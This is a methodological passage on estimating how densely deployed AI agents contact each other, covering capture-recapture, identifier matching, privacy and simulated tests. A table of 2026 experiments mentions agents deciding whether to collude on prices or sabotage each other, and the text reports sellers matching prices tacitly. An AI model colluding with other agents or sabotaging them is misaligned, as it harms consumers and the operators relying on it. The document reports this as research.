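The arrangement gave the researchers considerable independence, since Anthropic could review their findings only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Nobody could read the conversations to check whether Claude had misunderstood a question, so the researchers first tested their questions on a public set of conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude data. A question about contacts with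 other agents could easily have this problem, because the public conversations are mostly with people.

No single provider sees the links between providers in full, so joint computation would help measure them. Two providers can use cryptographic methods to count the messages that appear in both sets of records without showing each other the rest of their records. *A Crypto-Assisted Approach for Publishing Graph Statistics with Node Local Differential Privacy* (2022) combines cryptography with noise so that a server can publish a degree histogram from degrees that each user has already altered. For agents, the providers would also need a shared way to recognise the same agent in both datasets.

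OpenAI's planned safety system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A similar system, perhaps using some of the same technology, could send a count of contacts if customers agreed to that use.

Vetted access to raw records gives researchers the best chance of finding mistakes. Wijk and colleagues could compare OpenAI's transcripts with the message board itself, which they could not have done with published totals. But such access depends on trust, and few researchers are likely to get it. Anthropic, for example, chose its pilot partners partly because it already knew them.

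### How open should data holders be?

The case for openness is that a few companies hold most of the evidence and often use it to study their own questions rather than other people's. Without the data, a regulator or customer can't check a company's claim that its agents are too sparsely connected for an error to spread. Outside researchers may also find mistakes. For instance, the published counts for the Pilot Protocol were enough to show that one reading of its triangle figures was impossible.

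The argument for restricting release is that nobody can take back a dataset once others have copied it, and re-identification methods keep improving. Tianshi Li (2026) re-identified scientists in interviews that Anthropic had released, and withheld details of the method to avoid helping others do the same. Contact graphs add another risk because they show attackers where the hubs are, and simulations by Passaro and colleagues suggest that a small minority has the most influence at the hubs.

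The benefits of publishing contact data come largely from summary statistics such as κ, the number of links and the share of contacts recorded, while most of the danger comes from individual links and identifiable hubs. Data holders should generally publish the summary statistics with enough noise to protect single links, and privately tell the operators of the largest hubs that they run one.

Deciding how to release the largest degrees is harder, because they are useful to readers but an exact degree can identify an agent's owner. A range such as "between 256 and 511" is a reasonable compromise if several unrelated operators could plausibly have an agent with a degree in that range. If only one could, the data holder should ask that operator for consent before releasing the range.

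## Check the estimate with overlapping sources and simulated populations

Nobody has a complete contact graph to compare an estimate with, so any check has to be indirect. If two incomplete records cover the same agents, their overlap shows roughly how much both miss. An analyst can also simulate a population with a known κ, hide part of it as a real source would, and see whether the estimator recovers κ.

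### Use two lists to count the agents on neither

Suppose a model provider can identify 400 agents that used a public wiki last week, and the operator of a tool gateway can identify 300, with 60 agents on both lists. The provider's list includes 60 of the gateway's 300 agents, or 20%. If those 300 are typical, the provider's list covers about 20% of all the agents, so there are about 400 / 0.2 = 2,000. This method is capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals. For lists of A and B agents with C in common,

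N = A × B / C

The two lists contain 640 different agents, and the estimated total is 2,000, so an estimated 1,360 are on neither list. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400, counting only error due to chance.

Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024) set out the usual assumptions of capture-recapture estimation in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*. The population stays the same, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and on at least one list, every member of the population has the same chance of being included. Neither list contains duplicates or entries from outside the population, and records are matched between the lists without error.

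Agents can easily violate all of these. If half the agents on the wiki shut down and new ones replaced them before the second list began, the expected overlap would fall from 60 to 30. The estimate would then double to 4,000, although only 2,000 agents were running at any one time.

The lists also have to sample the same population. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, a group of 45 cooperating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities and a set of independent agents found 21, with 12 in common. The formula gives a total of about 466. But the researchers had told the independent agents to search only certain core directories, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside them. Excluding those finds lowers the estimate to about 233.

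### When both lists contain the same visible agents

Some agents are easier to detect than others. Suppose 200 busy agents each have a 50% chance of being on the provider's list and a 50% chance of being on the gateway's. For each of 6,000 quiet agents, the chances are 5% and 3.3%.

| | Agents | Provider's list | Gateway's list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Quiet | 6,000 | 300 | 200 | 10 |
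| Total | 6,200 | 400 | 300 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 2,000, less than a third of the true number. The overlap consists mostly of busy agents, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct 200 and 6,000. An analyst who knows how active each agent is should split the lists by activity before comparing them. Splitting doesn't help if the agents differ in some way that neither list records.

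Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, recommend giving a range instead of assuming independence. They use the odds ratio, which compares the odds of being on one list for members and non-members of the other. It is 1 if the lists are independent. With two lists,

number on neither = odds ratio × (only on A) × (only on B) / (on both)

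| Odds ratio | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 680 | 1,320 |
| 1 | 1,360 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,720 | 3,360 |
| 4 | 5,440 | 6,080 |

The true odds ratio in the example is about 4.1. The analyst can't calculate this from the two lists, so they have to choose a plausible range from what they know about the sources. Ratios below 1 are plausible too. If most companies use a single model provider, an agent on one provider's list is less likely to be on another's, and the estimate will be too high.

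With a third list, researchers can test whether pairs of lists are independent, but they must still make an assumption about all three together. Sun and colleagues used three samples to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels.

### Count missing links instead of missing agents

κ doesn't depend on the number of agents, but correcting it requires the share of links recorded. Capture–recapture can estimate that share if the two lists contain links.

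*MEDUSA* compares routing tables with measurements from a project called DIMES. Both record links between the independently run networks that make up the internet. About 28,000 links were in both sources, 21,000 only in the routing tables, and 15,000 only in DIMES. The formula gives about 75,000 links in total, so the routing tables would cover 65% of them and the two sources together 85%.

However, *AS Relationships* compares similar routing tables with links that network operators confirmed. The tables contained about half of the confirmed links, including 86.7% of those between customers and their providers but only 38.7% of those between peers. For half of the best-connected networks, the tables missed more than 70.5% of the links. A hub with 1,000 links and 29.5% coverage would appear to have 295, and dividing by the average coverage of 65% would raise the estimate to only 454. An analyst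 should therefore estimate coverage separately for the best-connected agents.

The same formula can estimate one agent's degree. If one record lists 40 contacts for an agent and another lists 30, with 12 in common, the estimate is 100. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* uses this approach for the internet, but only for networks with more than two links in both records. This restriction left 2,078 of 9,204 networks and raised the mean degree from 6.29 to 12.66, mainly by excluding networks with few links.

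### Match agents that have no stable name

Two organisations rarely use the same name for the same agent. A provider may identify it by an account key, a gateway by a service login, and a wiki by a username the agent made up. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Most of the identifiers in the sources described so far are local.

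Without a shared identifier, the analyst has to match agents by characteristics such as their model, prompt or times of activity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls characteristics like these partial identifiers, because they narrow the possibilities to a group without singling out one agent. Matching on them misses some true matches and adds some false ones. If the analyst misses a quarter of the 60 true matches, the overlap falls to 45 and the estimated total rises to 2,667. The two lists form 120,000 possible pairs, so even a false-match rate of one in 10,000 adds 12 matches, which alone would lower the estimate to 1,667. With both errors, the estimate is 2,105, which is close to the correct total only because the errors nearly cancel.

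Checking a random sample of pairs by hand gives the error rates needed for a correction. Here the analyst would subtract the 12 false matches from 57 and divide by 0.75 to get back to 60. Dasylva and colleagues propose a less laborious method, which estimates the errors from the number of matches per record.

### What agent identifiers would change

Several groups are developing identifiers that would work across organisations. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a unique identifier for each running instance, which could also link subagents to the agent that started them. If both lists contained such identifiers, matching would be a simple lookup.

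The identifier still has to refer to the right kind of node. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at a November meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, discussed how existing standards blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Identifying only the software would merge all its copies into one node, while identifying every run could split one agent into several nodes. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving a short-lived agent a new identifier each time it runs. Two lists from different days would then have no short-lived agents in common, and the formula would fail. The framework also records which agent a copy came from, so an analyst could group related copies before comparing the lists.

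The Agent Name Service ties an agent's identity to an internet domain name and records registrations in a public log. The project joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026), but Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the specifications as drafts. The example name on that page contains a version number and a domain. These would be enough to match a company's public service across two lists, but might not distinguish between running copies of that service.

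The first to register agents will probably be businesses that want other agents to find them. Comparing two lists of registered agents could then give a precise estimate of how many registered agents exist, but almost no information about unregistered ones.

Identifiers that simplify matching between lists also make people easier to track. Flanagan is particularly concerned that services could use these identifiers to link a person's activities in different contexts, such as looking for a job and managing an illness. A study could reduce this risk by giving each agent a temporary code for that comparison only and deleting the codes afterwards.

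### What simulations say about deployment

Simulations have complete records, but they don't solve the problem of missing contacts, because the researchers who build a simulation decide who can contact whom. Much of what they measure follows from that decision. The table shows this for Anthropic's August study and two other experiments from 2026.

| Experiment | Who could contact whom | Highest possible degree | What the agents decided |
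|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: finding vulnerabilities | 45 agents, through one forum | 44, not counting a separate judge | What to search, post and read |
| Anthropic: building a game | 10 to 80 agents, through a forum and a code repository | 79 | How to divide the work, unless the prompt assigned roles or a CEO |
| Anthropic: setting prices | 3 to 8 sellers, through a private channel or only a public price list | 7 | Whether to collude |
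| Anthropic: conflicting instructions | 3 agents, through one shared machine | 2 | Whether to sabotage each other or negotiate |
| Alisch and colleagues | 50 agents, through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces | 49 | Whether, when and with whom to communicate |
| *Collective Opinion Dynamics* | Agents linked in a network that the researchers varied | Set by the researchers | Their opinions |

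If all users of a forum count as each other's contacts, the group of 45 agents looking for vulnerabilities has a κ of 43, and a group of 80 agents building games has a κ of 78. Each figure is just the number of agents Anthropic launched in that group, minus two.

How the agents used the available channels is more informative. In the game experiment, agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly worked on their own files, while those running Sonnet 5 worked on shared ones. Changing the prompt made little difference. The sellers without a private channel still matched each other's prices to the penny using the public list, so a graph of direct messages would have missed this contact.

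*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) treats network structure as an experimental variable. This is a good way to study how structure affects opinions, but because the degrees are set by the experimental design, they are not findings.

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents different personalities and memories but no task, and let any agent contact any other. They counted two agents as sustained partners if the pair was in contact for at least seven consecutive hours. In ten runs of the same world, agents using Qwen3.5 averaged 3.2 sustained partners.

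The number of sustained partners varied widely by model. With the same personalities, agents had 2.6 on Llama 4 Scout, 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the last two figures come from one run each. Another set of personalities raised the Qwen3.5 figure from 3.2 to 13. These numbers are poor guesses for deployed agents, which usually have tasks, and Alisch and colleagues expect broader networks where agents share a task. Still, the differences between models suggest that anyone measuring a real contact graph should record each agent's model.

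Repeated runs can also give a false sense of accuracy. In the ten Qwen3.5 runs, 32 of 37 measures of the simulated world were stable, so one run is fairly representative of that configuration. That stability is not evidence about other configurations, and more repeats could never produce a hub with more than 49 contacts.

According to Alisch and colleagues, most earlier network studies restricted agents to choosing partners from a list. They include *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* among these studies, so its heavy-tailed degree distribution doesn't show that deployed agents would form hubs without such a list.

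### Public traces and benchmark tasks

Published traces have a similar limitation, because the contacts they record depend on which tasks were chosen. Many come from benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where a single agent fixes a software bug. The agent usually has nobody to contact, so its degree is zero even if it would contact many others in deployment. In customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. A classifier might correctly identify that customer as a model, but counting the conversation as contact between agents would be misleading, because the model stands in for a person.

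*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides traces from repeated runs of 12 multi-agent systems, taken from the official examples and tutorials of popular frameworks. Which agents called each other stayed fairly stable between runs, but the order of the calls varied. A system's design largely determined how similar its runs were. A degree distribution from these traces would therefore mostly reflect how tutorial writers arrange their agents. Companies may arrange theirs quite differently, since most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own agent software.

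GitHub's AgentLogs is closer to deployment because its agents worked on real projects, but it covers little beyond one product.

These collections are more useful for testing software than for estimating κ. An analyst can take a complete trace from one of the *MAESTRO* systems, delete some parent fields or agent names, and count how many links the extraction program still finds. This would give a realistic error rate for the simulated tests described next.

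### Test an estimator on a known graph

The basic procedure is to generate a graph with a known κ, remove the links a real source would miss, apply the estimator to what remains, and compare the estimate with the true value. The following test checks whether one provider can estimate κ when each company's agents mostly contact each other and a few hubs have many outside contacts.

1. Create 100 companies with 100 agents each.
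2. Link agents at random within each company, so that every agent has exactly six in-house contacts.
3. Link agents at random between companies, so that every agent also has exactly four outside contacts.
4. Make one agent a hub in each of ten companies. Give every hub 500 more contacts, drawn at random from ordinary agents at other companies, with no agent receiving more than one of these links. In this and the previous two steps, redraw any link that would duplicate another.
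5. Calculate κ from the complete graph.
6. Choose 20 companies as the provider's customers, including two that have a hub. Keep only links with both ends at these companies.
7. Calculate κ from the remaining links with each estimator.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 a hundred times with new random numbers, and report the median error and the spread.

The true κ is the same in every run, because the degrees are fixed. The ten hubs have 510 contacts each, 5,000 agents have 11 and the other 4,990 have 10:

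κ = (10 × 510 × 509 + 5,000 × 11 × 10 + 4,990 × 10 × 9) / 110,000 ≈ 32.7

The provider records all of its customers' in-house contacts. For outside contacts, 19 of the 99 other companies are customers, so the chance of recording one is p = 19/99, or about 19%. An estimator can use this difference. If an agent has a recorded in-house contacts and b recorded outside contacts, then

estimated κ = Σ [a(a − 1) + 2ab/p + b(b − 1)/p²] / Σ [a + b/p]

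where both sums cover all of the provider's agents. This weights each pair of contacts by the inverse of its chance of being recorded.

The test's design determines the approximate average results, so a program that gives very different averages probably contains a mistake. The last column gives results for the same test without step 4. Every agent then has ten contacts, and the true κ is 9.

| Estimator | With hubs (true κ 32.7) | Without hubs (true κ 9) |
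|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Divide by the provider's 20% market share | 37.0 | 29.3 |
| Divide by the share of its agents' contacts recorded (63% or 68%) | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| Correct in-house and outside contacts separately | 32.7 | 9.0 |

Dividing by market share works fairly well in the first graph only by coincidence. In the second, it exaggerates in-house contacts so much that it gives a κ of 29 even though there are no hubs. Dividing by the share of contacts recorded works when every agent has the same mix of contacts, but it fails here because nearly all of the hubs' contacts are outside ones. Only the separate correction gives the right average in both graphs.

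Even that estimator can be far off in a single run. If the 20 customers are chosen at random from the 100 companies, there is about a 10% chance that none of them has a hub. The estimate would be about 9 with no hubs, 21 with one and 52 with four. The formula is unbiased when the customers include a typical number of hubs, but a provider can't tell from its own records whether they do.

Other methods also need to be tested on several kinds of graph. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* reports the median error in the degree distribution over 100 trials. On random graphs with 10,000 nodes and no large hubs, the capture–recapture method for individual degrees reduced the error from 3.51% to 0.46%. On graphs of the same size with hubs, it raised the error from 3.03% to 4.31%. On graphs whose nodes linked only to near neighbours, forming tight clusters, the error fell only from 3.55% to 3.16%.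 A researcher who tested only the first kind of graph might recommend the method for finding hubs.

Step 6 can also represent other sources. For company traces, the program can keep each trace with 10% probability and remove links whose writer's or reader's trace is missing. For a public platform, it can stop recording replies to a post after the first 1,000. For text matching, it can also add false links.

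A good result shows only that the estimator can handle the losses in the simulation, so the simulated loss rates should come from measurements where possible, such as the message-tracing check by Wijk and colleagues. It also helps if one person generates the graph and another estimates κ without knowing its true value, because an analyst who knows the value may keep adjusting the method until the estimate matches it.

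### A reporting checklist

A reader needs at least the following information to judge a published κ. The last column shows how the provider in the test might fill in the checklist; the window and privacy method are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Session, instance, configuration, account or operator, and how copies were merged | Running instances, not merged |
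| Link | Routes included, direction and weight | Messages and read-after-write, treated as undirected and unweighted |
| Window | Dates and length | 1–30 November 2026 |
| Population | Which agents the estimate describes, including those without contacts | 2,000 agents at 20 companies |
| Coverage | Share of contacts recorded, and the evidence for it | All in-house contacts and 19% of outside ones, assuming that companies choose contacts regardless of provider |
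| Selection rule | Why these agents are in the data | All customers' agents, whatever they did |
| Estimator | Formula, and its error on graphs with known κ | Separate correction for in-house and outside contacts; average error near zero in two test graphs |
| Missing hubs | κ without the largest hub, and κ if the data missed or over-represented hubs | 33, or 21 without the largest hub; 9 to 52 if the number of hubs among customers varied from none to four |
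| Privacy treatment | Suppression, caps and noise, and their effect on κ | Noise that protects single links; no cap on degree |
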